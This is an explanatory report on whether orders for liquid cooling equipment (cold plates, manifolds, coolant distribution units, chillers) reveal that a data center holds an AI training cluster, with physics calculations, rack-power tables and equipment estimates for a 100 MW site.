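# Liquid cooling plant as a sign of AI training clusters

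## What is being told apart, and how does heat leave a data center?

A data center is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a building whose servers draw 50 megawatts has to remove about 50 megawatts of heat. For most of the industry's history, moving air carried that heat away. The chips that companies now buy for artificial intelligence run so hot and sit so close together that builders increasingly pipe liquid to them. This takes cold plates, pumps and heat exchangers that an ordinary server hall doesn't need, so an order for such equipment might indicate that the building is meant for AI.

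An observer may learn from a supplier's announcement or a building permit that someone has ordered liquid cooling for a large new building. The building could house an AI training cluster, which is a large group of AI chips networked together to train AI models. Training means feeding a model large amounts of data while an optimization algorithm adjusts it to perform better. The building could also be a conventional data center, which mostly runs general-purpose servers for websites, company software and rented cloud computing.

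Researchers who map AI computing need to know which data centers hold AI training clusters. Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images and permits to estimate the power, computing capacity and cost of the world's largest AI data centers, and publishes the results. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a similar model, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

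Governments need one too, because some restrict who may have AI chips. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles these restrictions. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells chip sellers to be wary of a data center that cannot affirm it has the power, cooling capacity or space to run what it is buying. This reverses the inference from cooling to chips, because the seller already knows about the chips and missing cooling suggests that they will end up somewhere else.

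The same problem arises in proposals for verifying international agreements on AI, under which one state might have to find data centers that another had hidden. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that suppliers' public statements and private records could help, but they list this only as a supplementary method, one too narrow or too easy to get around to verify an agreement by itself.

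### Four questions in one

Asking what will run in a building means asking four questions: whether it is a data center, whether it holds AI chips, how much computing power it holds, and whether anyone will use that power for training. Evidence that settles one question can leave the others unresolved.

Cooling machinery alone does not show that a building is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that a chiller, a machine that cools water, could also be at a hospital, hotel or office block. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore relies on a combination of features: cooling units outside the building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. An order for server cold plates is stronger evidence, because a hotel would have no use for them.

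It is harder to tell whether the building holds AI chips. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. *Integrated Design Principles*, from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, divides the industry into two groups. The first is traditional data centers full of general-purpose processors, which are still the majority and which air alone can cool. The second is dense halls where liquid cooling has become standard, and it includes scientific supercomputers as well as AI. Cooling engineers therefore distinguish dense facilities from sparse ones, which is close to, but not the same as, distinguishing AI from everything else.

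Quantity matters because both a few racks and a campus of ten buildings can use liquid cooling, and because rules tend to have thresholds. BIS's guidance recommends extra scrutiny for data centers able to run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips. In November 2026 a further rule from BIS (2026), with a much lower threshold, extended the controls to remote use of American chips through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a license to supply a data center that they know will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number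 of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw around 130 megawatts, and at that rate 760 would draw about one megawatt.

Cooling is least useful for telling whether a cluster is used for training. The main alternative is inference, also called serving, which means running a finished model to respond to its users. Both can happen on the same racks. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia sells its GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet of 72 AI chips, for both purposes. The amount of heat does not help much either, since *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review focused on power, describes the absolute power requirements of training and inference as comparable.

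A rack may not stick to one use. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a shared pool of GPUs in which user requests get priority and training jobs take the remaining chips, so a chip might switch between the two as demand changes. The category of training has also become blurry. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes how a single large job has given way to a mix that includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, with a dedicated network that lets the company allocate this work across sites. Generating synthetic data means running an existing model to produce text, which is the same kind of work a chip does when it serves customers. Even with a full list of a building's jobs, it might be unclear what share to count as training.

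Training and serving differ physically in the timing of their power draw. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Serving has no such regular cycle because requests arrive and finish at irregular times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, show on simulated data centers that a meter on the facility's power supply could detect the training cycle, though any other load with a similar cycle would also trigger it. An order for pumps and pipes doesn't reveal this difference, because the buyer has to size them for the full heat of the racks in either case.

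Some people who watch data centers don't need to know whether a site is used for training. The November 2026 rule, for example, depends mainly on where the companies that receive the computing are headquartered. This is no easier to infer from a cooling plant than training is, and Epoch AI reports that companies often keep secret which AI company uses a given site and how much of it they use.

### From the chip to the outside air

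How much an order can reveal depends on where in the building the equipment goes, and for that it helps to follow the heat.

In an air-cooled hall, the chip passes its heat through a thin conductive layer into a heat sink, a block of metal fins on top of it. Fans inside the server blow air across the fins and out into the hall. A room air handler, essentially a big fan and a coil of pipe carrying cold water, draws in the hot air. The water absorbs heat from the air, and the cooled air goes back to the servers. In the old-fashioned and rather wasteful design that Ontiveros and colleagues use as an illustration, the water enters the coil at 7°C and leaves at 13°C, and the air reaches the servers at 22°C.

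The water must then lose its heat. On most days in most places, it is colder than the outdoor air, and heat does not flow from cold to warm unaided, so the water passes through a chiller. There it warms a refrigerant, a fluid with a low boiling point, which evaporates. A compressor squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than its surroundings, so it releases heat and condenses. A valve then lowers the pressure, which cools the refrigerant, and the cycle repeats. Chillers use a lot of electricity because of the compressor.

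The two main types of chiller look quite different from outside. An air-cooled chiller stands on the roof or beside the building and blows outdoor air over the hot refrigerant. A water-cooled chiller usually sits indoors and transfers its heat to another loop of water, which runs to a cooling tower. In the common wet type of tower, some of that water evaporates and carries the heat away.

Operators can skip the refrigeration when the weather is cold enough and send the water straight to a tower or a dry cooler. A dry cooler is a radiator with fans, like a car's, that cools water with outside air alone. Chillers, towers and dry coolers make up a building's heat-rejection plant. Some large cloud companies do without most of this plant. They filter outside air, blow it through the hall and push it out again, so the building may show no chiller, tower or dry cooler.

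A liquid-cooled hall differs at the start of this path. In direct-to-chip cooling, the kind that matters most for AI, a metal cold plate replaces the heat sink. Coolant flows through the plate, picks up the chip's heat and leaves through a manifold, a set of pipes on the rack that supplies and drains every server in it. The extra plumbing is justified because a liter of liquid can carry far more heat than a liter of air.

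The coolant runs from the manifold to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet of pumps and controls. The CDU usually contains a heat exchanger, where heat passes through thin metal from the coolant to the building's own water without the two liquids mixing. The coolant then returns to the chips, and the building's water, known as facility water, carries the heat onward. Ontiveros and colleagues put the typical capacity of a CDU above one megawatt. A single unit could therefore cool the 760 or so H100s at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply, so an observer who waits for a large CDU order may notice a cluster too late.

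A rear-door heat exchanger falls between air and liquid cooling. It is a water-filled radiator that hangs on the back of a rack and absorbs heat from the air leaving ordinary fan-cooled servers. Vendors often market it as liquid cooling, and some installations add a CDU to control the flow of water. A CDU on an order form is therefore weaker evidence of direct-to-chip cooling than cold plates are.

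Room air handlers and CDUs can transfer heat to the same central facility water loop, and the same chillers, towers or dry coolers can remove it. An air-cooled hall of company servers and a liquid-cooled hall of AI chips may therefore look alike from outside.

ASHRAE notes that the latest GPUs accept facility water as warm as 45°C, which outdoor air can cool in all but extreme heat, so an AI site may need only dry coolers, while a traditional hall that uses 7°C water needs refrigeration. This is only a tendency, because many conventional operators also run their halls warm to save on chillers. The indoor part of an order (cold plates, manifolds, CDUs) is therefore much better evidence of the type of server than the outdoor part.

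### Measuring size and counting errors

The first measure of a server hall is its rack density. A rack is a wardrobe-sized cabinet that holds a stack of servers, and its density is the electrical power it draws, in kilowatts, which is also the heat it gives off. Ontiveros and colleagues give 15 to 20 kilowatts as typical for modern cloud computing and 120 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* gives 190 to 230 for the more recent Vera Rubin version. Density determines how the heat has to leave the rack and is independent of the number of racks.

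The size of a whole site is usually measured by its IT power, which is the power drawn by servers and network equipment, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the power of the entire facility divided by the IT power, so a site that draws 50 megawatts to run 40 megawatts of equipment has a PUE of 1.25. Ordinary PUE is an average over months or a year. Epoch AI also uses a peak PUE, the ratio of total facility capacity to IT capacity, which tends to be somewhat higher because the cooling must handle the hottest afternoon.

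A low PUE alone does not establish that a data center uses liquid cooling. ASHRAE credits well-designed liquid-cooled buildings with values near 1.10, against 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional ones, but the largest cloud companies reach 1.1 to 1.2 with air. Liquid cooling can also raise PUE while lowering total power use because, as Ontiveros and colleagues describe, the fans inside a server generally count as IT equipment. A hall whose servers draw 100 kilowatts, including 10 for fans, and which uses another 20 for cooling and losses, has a PUE of 1.20. If liquid cooling cuts the fans to 2 kilowatts and nothing else changes, the total falls from 120 to 112 kilowatts, but the PUE rises to 1.22.

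Computing capacity needs its own unit, since newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a site's theoretical peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI training:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A cluster's size in H100-equivalents is its chips' total peak speed divided by the peak speed of one H100, so 10,000 chips that are each two and a half times as fast count as 25,000. Real workloads run below peak speed. Cooling plant can at best indicate how much heat a building can remove, and therefore its IT power. Converting that power to H100-equivalents requires guessing which chips are inside.

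An observer who relies on cooling to identify AI clusters can make two kinds of error. A miss is an AI cluster that lacks the sign, such as one cooled by air. A false alarm is a site that shows the sign but is not an AI cluster, such as a weather service's supercomputer. Counting any large order for chillers as a sign reduces misses but adds false alarms, while requiring cold plates does the opposite. Which sites count as errors also depends on which of the four questions the observer is asking. A liquid-cooled building that only serves finished models is a correct identification if the observer is looking for AI chips, but a false alarm if the observer is looking for training.

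## Why do racks of AI chips need liquid cooling?

Air and water both carry heat out of a rack according to the same equation:

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Mass flow is how many kilograms of fluid pass through the rack each second. Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of the fluid by one degree Celsius, about 1,005 joules for air and 4,186 for water. The rack's power sets the left-hand side of the equation, so the engineer has to find a fluid and a flow to match.

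An 8 kW rack of ordinary company servers gives off 8,000 joules of heat a second. A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms and absorbs about 18,000 joules if it warms by 15°C as it passes through. The rack therefore needs about 0.44 cubic meters of air a second, which server fans can easily supply.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 130 kW in operation, the middle of the range given by the server maker Supermicro. By the same calculation, cooling it with air takes 7.2 cubic meters a second, enough to replace all the air in a 50-square-meter apartment about every 17 seconds, and all of that air has to pass through one cabinet. Water that warms by 10°C carries away about 42,000 joules per liter, so the rack needs only 3.1 liters a second, which a pipe 5 centimeters wide can carry. For each degree of warming, water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air.

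Nvidia's specifications are close to this result. According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the coolant in its newest racks is three parts water to one part propylene glycol and can enter at 45°C and leave at about 55°C. Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* specifies at least 1.5 liters a minute for each kilowatt, or 3.25 liters a second for 130 kW. The small excess over the figure for pure water is about what one would expect, because the glycol mixture holds less heat.

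### Where air cooling runs out

The less air a rack receives, the hotter that air gets. If a 130 kW rack received only the airflow that suits a 20 kW rack, about 1.1 cubic meters a second, the air would warm by nearly 100°C. To leave at 60°C, it would have to enter at almost −40°C. Nvidia says the air for a rack of about 120 kW would have to be below freezing or move at close to gale speed.

A rack is about 0.6 meters wide and 2 meters high, so 7.2 cubic meters of air a second flowing through its whole face would move at an average of 6 meters a second. But most of the face is solid equipment. If 40 percent of it is open, the air has to move at 15 meters a second, which is a near gale on the Beaufort scale.

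Fans also need a great deal of power to do this. A fan's power is the volume of air it moves each second, multiplied by the pressure it works against and divided by its efficiency. The pressure needed to push air through the same gaps rises roughly with the square of the air's speed, so the power rises roughly with the cube. Slowing a fan by 10 percent therefore saves 27 percent of its energy, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Raising a cabinet from 20 kW to 130 kW takes 6.5 times the air and about 275 times the fan power. If the fans in the 20 kW rack used 1 kW, those in the denser rack would need 275 kW, about twice as much as the computers, and all of that would turn into heat too.

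Nobody builds such a rack. Designers widen the gaps and fit bigger, slower fans, which takes up space and so lowers the density.

Room cooling also has limits. Many modern halls use fan walls, which are large banks of fans and water coils along one side. Ontiveros and colleagues put the typical capacity of a unit at 500 to 600 kW, enough for about 70 racks of 8 kW but only four of 130 kW. They rate rear-door heat exchangers, which reduce the problem by capturing heat at the back of each rack, at 30 to 40 kW, or somewhat above 50 kW with extra fans in the door. Air-cooled servers therefore become impractical somewhere around 50 kW a rack. That threshold is a judgment about cost and noise, and a buyer willing to accept more of both could go higher.

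### Getting heat out of the chip

A chip's heat has to leave through a very small area before a fluid can carry it away. An Nvidia H100 gives off up to 700 watts, most of it from a piece of silicon of about 8 square centimeters. Its heat flux, or heat per unit of area, is on the order of 85 watts per square centimeter, roughly ten times that of a kitchen hot plate.

The temperature of the chip follows from a second equation:

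chip temperature = coolant temperature + chip power × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is the number of degrees a chip warms for each watt of heat it gives off. If the chip has to stay below 85°C and the air arrives at 25°C, the chip can warm by at most 60 degrees. A 700-watt chip therefore needs a thermal resistance of no more than 0.086 degrees per watt. For a 1,500-watt chip, which Ontiveros and colleagues expected to ship in 2026, the limit falls to 0.04.

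With air, designers lower the thermal resistance by speeding up the flow or adding metal fins. Ontiveros and colleagues partly attribute the bulk of H100 servers to their oversized heat sinks. Such a server typically fills eight rack units of 4.4 centimeters each, while a server with only general-purpose processors can fit into one or two. A cold plate can be thin and still have a low resistance because water absorbs heat from metal far more readily than air does. Nvidia reports that its fully liquid-cooled design fits a system that once filled six rack units into two. Liquid cooling therefore helps designers build the dense racks that require it.

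*Hotter Than a Hot Tub* quotes Richard Whitmore, the head of the cooling company Motivair, as saying that liquid cooling became mandatory once the power of a single chip passed a certain level. He sells the equipment, and manufacturers still offer powerful accelerators in bulky air-cooled servers, so the threshold is probably less sharp than he suggests.

### Why not spread the chips out?

A buyer could avoid much of this trouble by spreading the equipment across more racks. Seven racks of less than 20 kW each can hold the same equipment as one 130 kW rack, and air can cool each of them. Buyers pack the chips together anyway mainly because of the wiring between them.

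A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many. The chips have to exchange partial results repeatedly as they calculate, and slow links leave expensive chips idle. Nvidia's fast link between GPUs is called NVLink. Nvidia's *Hardware*, a guide to the GB200 version of the rack, describes 18 trays with four GPUs and two general-purpose processors each, nine trays of switches, and a backplane of passive copper cables at the rear that joins them all.

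"Passive" cables contain no electronics to boost the signal. They are cheap and use no power of their own, but at these speeds a signal fades within a couple of meters. All 72 GPUs therefore have to sit close to the switches, which in practice means in the same cabinet. Optical fiber reaches much further, but converting signals to light and back uses power and adds expense.

Links between racks are much slower than links within a rack. For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia lists 3 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU, against 0.45 for its ordinary network connections. If the designers had spread the 72 GPUs over seven racks without changing the type of cable, most of the traffic between them would have had to use the slower links.

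This reason for density might weaken as optics improve, because cheap optical links could let designers leave more room between chips. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe two announced systems, the Rubin Ultra NVL576 and the Feynman NVL1152, which span several racks and use optics for NVLink-type connections. Nvidia seems to be using optical links to join more GPUs together rather than to spread them out, so there is little sign yet that racks will become sparser.

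### Rack power by generation

Nvidia began selling racks of 72 GPUs with the GB200 and followed it with the GB300 and Vera Rubin. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a mix of liquid and air cooling for the GB200 but does not give the proportions. HPE and Lenovo, which build and sell versions of these racks, publish the proportions. The last row of the table is for a planned rack called Kyber. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the figure at a conference in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*.

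| Rack | Power | Heat to liquid | Heat to air | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | about 120 kW | most | the rest | Nvidia |
| GB200 NVL72 | 132 kW | 115 kW (87%) | 17 kW (13%) | HPE |
| GB300 NVL72 | 132 to 140 kW | about 90% | about 10% | HPE |
| GB300 NVL72 | 135 kW, with peaks up to 155 kW | about 90% | about 10% | Lenovo |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW at the highest setting | 100% | none | Nvidia |
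| Kyber (planned) | about 600 kW | liquid-cooled, share not given | not given | Data Center Dynamics |

The two figures for the GB200 may differ because HPE's is the most the rack can draw and Nvidia's is a more typical load. Nvidia's rack has eight 33 kW power shelves, half of them spare, so the working half can supply 132 kW.

In these earlier racks, the parts without cold plates give off their heat to the air. In the GB200, liquid cools the GPUs and general-purpose processors, while fans cool the network cards, storage and power supplies. Lenovo elsewhere puts the air-cooled part of a GB300 rack at 18 kW, so its "90 percent" is probably rounded up a little. By either figure, the leftover heat is as much as a whole rack gives off in a typical cloud data center. A hall of GB200 or GB300 racks therefore needs about as much air handling as a cloud hall with the same number of racks, plus all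 the liquid cooling. An order for ordinary room air handlers doesn't show that a building is conventional.

Nvidia describes Rubin as the first generation in which liquid cools every component, with no fans in the system. Nvidia's reference design for a whole facility still includes air handlers, because other equipment in the building releases heat into the room. Air handlers should make up a smaller part of a facility's cooling order than before.

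The power use of a Vera Rubin rack is less certain. The 227 kW in the table comes from Nvidia's power planning guide, while its facility design, dated August 2026, lists 330 kW for a cabinet of the same name. Both figures are thermal design power, which Nvidia defines as a planning level, not a prediction of what a real workload draws. Nvidia's product page gives a more realistic idea of the average. It describes a 100-megawatt site that uses Nvidia's power-management software and holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 556 racks. That is 180 kW per rack, including its share of the cooling and networking.

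The gap between peak and average power use affects what operators buy. Nvidia advises them to size the cooling at the racks for the GPUs' highest power setting, and the building's water loop for a lower, more efficient setting. Any single rack can then run at full power as long as the others do not all do so at once. Adding up the capacity of the indoor cooling units on an order would therefore tend to overestimate the site's total heat output.

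Kyber, at 600 kW, would go well beyond all of these. Air that warmed by 15°C would have to flow at 33 cubic meters a second to cool it, which rules out air cooling. heise online's *Kyber Rack* reports that one system will hold up to 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs and that Nvidia planned it for the second half of 2027. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relays a report by SemiAnalysis that blames the delay on the midplane, a circuit board that connects the parts of the rack. Nvidia denies the delay, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026). If SemiAnalysis is right, the short electrical links that lead designers to build dense racks are also delaying Kyber.

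### How unusual is a dense rack?

Most data centers have far lower rack densities. In its annual survey in spring 2026, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, asked owners and operators for the most common rack density in their facility (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*). The average of nearly 700 answers passed 11 kW per rack for the first time, up from 9 kW a year earlier.

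A small number of very dense sites account for most of that rise. Excluding facilities whose typical rack is above 30 kW, the average was 7.8 kW, up from 7.5 kW in 2025. The most common answer was 4 to 5 kW, as it has been for more than a decade. Donnellan and colleagues expect most new racks of current servers to settle around 10 kW, which air can easily cool. Ordinary upgrades are therefore unlikely to make many conventional operators adopt liquid cooling soon.

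In the same survey, the densest rack was below 30 kW at 76 percent of facilities. About 13 percent had at least one rack above 50 kW, where air-cooled servers become impractical. So roughly seven facilities in eight had no rack that clearly needed liquid cooling.

These percentages count facilities rather than megawatts, so a company server room with one experimental AI rack counts as much as a giant campus full of them. If 94 of 100 data centers were conventional and drew 5 megawatts each, and the other six were dense and drew 200 megawatts each, the dense ones would be 6 percent of the facilities but draw 72 percent of the power. The real proportions are unknown, but the chance that a large new building holds very dense racks may be higher than 13 percent.

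The sample probably also leans towards smaller and older sites. Ontiveros and colleagues object that Uptime's average for energy efficiency comes from a survey that largely leaves out the biggest cloud companies, and the same objection would apply to its density figures. Uptime says its respondents include people who manage infrastructure at the world's largest IT organizations, but one answer from such a company could represent far more computing than one from a regional bank.

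### Density is the cause

The cooling a rack needs depends on how much heat it produces, so a 130 kW rack needs the same 3.1 liters of water a second whether it simulates the weather or trains a language model. Direct-to-chip cooling is also older than the current demand for AI. Ontiveros and colleagues note that it was long confined to government supercomputers, with racks above 100 kW, and to Google's own AI hardware.

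An AI builder who accepts bulkier servers, more floor space and fewer GPUs on each set of fast copper links can still use air cooling. An order for cold plates is therefore direct evidence of dense racks. It is stronger evidence of AI if few other buyers pack their racks as tightly and few AI clusters use less dense racks.

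## What cooling equipment does an AI cluster buy?

Halls of dense AI racks and ordinary server halls both have air handlers, so any sign of AI is more likely to be in the liquid cooling system. Some parts of that system fit only one model of server board, while others would work with almost any liquid-cooled machine. The most specialized parts usually arrive at the site already inside the servers, which makes them harder for an observer to see.

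### Parts inside the rack

Designers size a cold plate by the chip's power. The B300, the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack, uses up to 1,100 watts, according to Lenovo. If coolant arrives at 45°C and the chip has to stay below 85°C, the thermal resistance between them can be at most 0.036 degrees per watt. That is less than half the limit for a 700-watt H100 cooled by air at 25°C.

The cold plate also has to match the circuit board. It must touch each hot component at the right height, and its screws and pipe fittings must clear everything around them. Lenovo's parts list for the GB300 rack includes an assembly of cold plates and internal piping for every compute tray, with "GB300" in the assembly's name. Some of the rack's cold plates cool parts other than AI chips, including general-purpose processors, network adapters and the chips that route traffic between GPUs.

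Coolant reaches the trays through two vertical stainless-steel manifolds at the back of the rack, one for supply and one for return. Engineers size them for the flow the whole rack needs. Their outlets have to line up with the trays, and a GB300 rack has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Lenovo lets the customer choose whether coolant enters at the top or the bottom, but otherwise the manifold's shape follows Nvidia's reference design. It would probably fit the same Nvidia rack from another server maker, but not a rack with its trays arranged differently.

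Each tray connects to the manifolds through quick disconnects. These couplings have valves that close when a technician pulls the tray out, so repairing one server doesn't require draining the rack. Each tray needs one connection for supply and one for return, so a rack has at least 54. Engineers size the couplings by the flow through each tray. Lenovo specifies a type called UQDB04. UQD stands for "universal quick disconnect", an open standard that several manufacturers follow, so the same couplings fit many kinds of liquid-cooled server. Nvidia's racks used so many that they caused a shortage in early 2025, according to Ontiveros and colleagues.

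The rack ships without water, so someone has to buy coolant for the site, which can be deionized water or a glycol mixture known as PG25. The amount depends largely on the length and width of the pipes. Neither liquid is distinctive of an AI cluster. Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI*, an equipment list from a maker of power and cooling systems, lists a similar glycol mixture for the outdoor chillers, and a conventional data center could use one in its chillers too.

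### Coolant distribution units

Engineers size a CDU by how much heat it can transfer and how much coolant it can pump. The flow needed depends heavily on the temperature of the coolant when it reaches the rack. According to Lenovo, a GB300 rack needs 59 liters a minute if the coolant arrives at 25°C and 177 if it arrives at 45°C. In both cases, the coolant would leave at about 55°C. Coolant that arrives at 45°C can therefore warm by only 10 degrees instead of 30, so the rack needs three times the flow to remove the same heat.

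The extra flow raises the pressure needed to push coolant through the rack eightfold, from 2.3 to 18.4 pounds per square inch, and raises the pumping power for that part of the loop about 24-fold. An operator who runs the coolant warm to avoid refrigeration may therefore have to buy more or larger CDUs for the same number of chips.

The heat a CDU can transfer depends on its approach temperature, the difference in temperature between the building's water entering the unit and the coolant leaving for the racks. A unit can transfer more heat if the operator accepts a wider gap. Vertiv rates its units at a gap of 4°C, and CoolIT Systems' *CHx2000 CDU* uses 5°C, so the two companies' capacities are not strictly comparable.

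The smallest CDUs fit inside a rack. Supermicro's *In-Rack Coolant Distribution Unit (CDU)* describes one that takes up four rack units, removes up to 250 kW of heat and serves only the rack it sits in. In-row CDUs are separate cabinets that stand among the racks and serve several of them. Vertiv's largest is 1.2 meters square and 2.4 meters high, weighs 1.8 tonnes when full and uses about 48 kW of power.

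Larger coolant distribution units (CDUs) can stand outside the server hall. Schneider Electric, which owns the Motivair brand, reports that large operators increasingly put CDUs in a technical corridor beside the hall, where they are easier to service. Trane (2025), an air-conditioning manufacturer, offers facility-scale units of 2.5 to 10 MW. *Trane launches LiquidStack CDU 2.X for AI data centres* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Trane also sells a 14 MW modular system.

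In buildings without a suitable water supply, a liquid-to-air CDU can release the heat into the room, where ordinary air handlers remove it. Supermicro offers 180 kW and 240 kW versions with its GB200 rack, and Data Centre Solutions' *Vertiv expands liquid cooling portfolio* describes a 70 kW model suited to existing halls. An operator could install a few AI racks this way without changing the building's central cooling.

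The table gives the main current units from three large suppliers. Schneider Electric (2026) lists Motivair models from 105 kW to 2.5 MW, and the company added the 3.5 MW model in September 2026. CoolIT Systems' *CHx1500 CDU* describes the smaller CoolIT unit.

| CDU | Capacity | Load the maker suggests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertiv CoolChip 600 | 0.6 MW | company data center, single group of racks | Vertiv |
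| Vertiv CoolChip 1350 | 1.35 MW | company data center, large scale | Vertiv |
| Vertiv CoolChip 2300 | 2.3 MW | several groups of racks, or a campus | Vertiv |
| CoolIT CHx1500 | 1.5 MW | up to 9 GB200 racks or 63 enterprise racks | CoolIT Systems |
| CoolIT CHx2000 | 2 MW | up to 12 GB200 racks or 74 enterprise racks | CoolIT Systems |
| Motivair MCDU-70 | 2.5 MW | several together for 10 MW or more | Schneider Electric |
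| Motivair WCDU | 3.5 MW | up to 20 together, for halls of 30 to 40 MW | Schneider Electric |

### Pipes and room air handlers

Pipework connects the CDUs to the racks, and engineers size it by flow. The pipe connections on Vertiv's 2.3 MW unit are six inches wide. Industry EMEA's *Liquid cooling infrastructure expands for AI data centers* reports that Vertiv also sells manifolds for a whole row of racks. Filters in the CDU catch particles larger than 25 or 50 microns, which could block the narrow channels in the cold plates. The same equipment can cool servers with any chips, as long as the flow, pressure and materials suit them.

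Engineers size the room air handlers by the heat that the liquid leaves behind, plus the heat from any racks without cold plates.

### An equipment list for 100 MW

As a rough estimate, 100 MW of IT power would supply about 770 racks at 130 kW each, if the racks used all of it. If liquid took 87 percent of the heat, as in HPE's GB200 rack, and each coolant distribution unit (CDU) carried 2 MW, the site would need 44 working CDUs, or 55 with one spare for every four.

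Vertiv's reference design provides figures to replace some of these assumptions. It covers 6.9 MW of GB200 equipment in six identical pods. Each pod has eight 130 kW racks and eight air-cooled 14 kW racks for networking and storage. Vertiv's figures imply that liquid removes 80 percent of the heat from the 130 kW racks, somewhat less than HPE's share. Across the whole pod, liquid removes 72 percent of the heat and air removes the other 28 percent.

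At 100 MW, this design would have 87 pods and about 50,000 GPUs. The table compares it with 100 MW of ordinary servers at 8 kW a rack. That density falls within the range of 5 to 10 kW a rack that designers planned for until a few years ago, according to *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz, 2026). The tray, manifold and coupling counts assume that each dense rack is laid out like Lenovo's. The air-cooling row uses fan walls of 500 to 600 kW and leaves out spares.

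| Item | GB200 site | Ordinary servers |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 696 at 130 kW and 696 at 14 kW | 12,500 at 8 kW |
| Trays with cold plates | about 18,800 | none |
| Rack manifolds | about 1,400 | none |
| Quick-disconnect connections | at least 37,600 | none |
| Heat to liquid | 72 MW | none |
| Working CDUs | 6 to 696, depending on type | none |
| Heat to room air | 28 MW | 100 MW |
| Fan walls | 47 to 56 | 167 to 200 |

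The AI site still needs more than a quarter as much air cooling as the conventional one. Both sites have to get rid of 100 MW of heat, which limits how much their outdoor plant can differ in capacity.

The number of CDUs a site needs depends on their size. For the same chips, the site could use 696 in-rack units, 21 of Schneider's 3.5 MW units (before any spares), or six of Trane's 14 MW systems.

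A CDU's rated capacity can also overstate the heat it carries in practice. CoolIT Systems' *CoolIT CHx 2000* recommends one 2 MW unit for every 12 GB300 racks, which together put only about 1.4 MW of heat into the coolant. Flow is probably what keeps the unit from serving more racks. With coolant at 45°C, 12 of these racks would need about 2,100 liters a minute by Lenovo's figures, and the CHx2000 can pump 2,400. CoolIT Systems (2025) bases the 2 MW rating on 1.2 liters a minute per kilowatt. At the 1.5 liters that Nvidia specifies for its newest facility design, the same pumps would support only 1.6 MW.

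At 12 racks per unit, the 100 MW site would need 58 working CDUs, not 44. This is a small order for a large supplier, since CoolIT advertises an output of 100 CHx2000 units a week.

Spare units also increase the CDU capacity a site buys. *Motivair by Schneider Electric introduces 2.5MW CDU* (Pollock, 2026) describes groups of six units for a 10 MW load, with four working and two in reserve. The site's 72 MW of liquid heat would require eight such groups, or 48 CDUs with a combined capacity of 120 MW. Vertiv's design gives each pod two 1,368 kW CDUs, either of which could cool the pod alone, for a total of 174 CDUs with a combined capacity of 238 MW. An observer who assumed that the site's IT power equaled its total CDU capacity would overestimate it by 20 percent in the first case and 138 percent in the second.

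The list would be different again for Vera Rubin racks, whose heat would all go into liquid. At 227 kW each, about 440 racks would use the full 100 MW. A 3.5 MW CDU could cool 15 of them, so the cluster would need 30 working CDUs.

### Does an item closer to the chip reveal more about it?

The equipment closest to the chip probably reveals the most about it. A cold plate shaped for the GB300 board identifies that board, a CDU indicates a liquid-cooled load, and a chiller shows only that something gives off heat.

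| Item | What it fits | What an order for it shows | Likely buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-plate assembly | one server board | the chip model | server maker |
| Rack manifold | racks with one layout of trays | the rack design | server maker or rack integrator |
| Quick disconnects | servers that follow the same standard | liquid-cooled servers | server maker or rack integrator |
| CDU | most liquid-cooled loads of the right size | liquid cooling of some kind | server maker, operator or contractor |
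| Row pipework | most liquid-cooled racks | liquid cooling of some kind | operator or contractor |
| Coolant | many cooling systems | very little | operator or contractor |
| Room air handlers | almost any server hall | heat in a room | contractor |
| Chillers and dry coolers | many kinds of building | heat | contractor |

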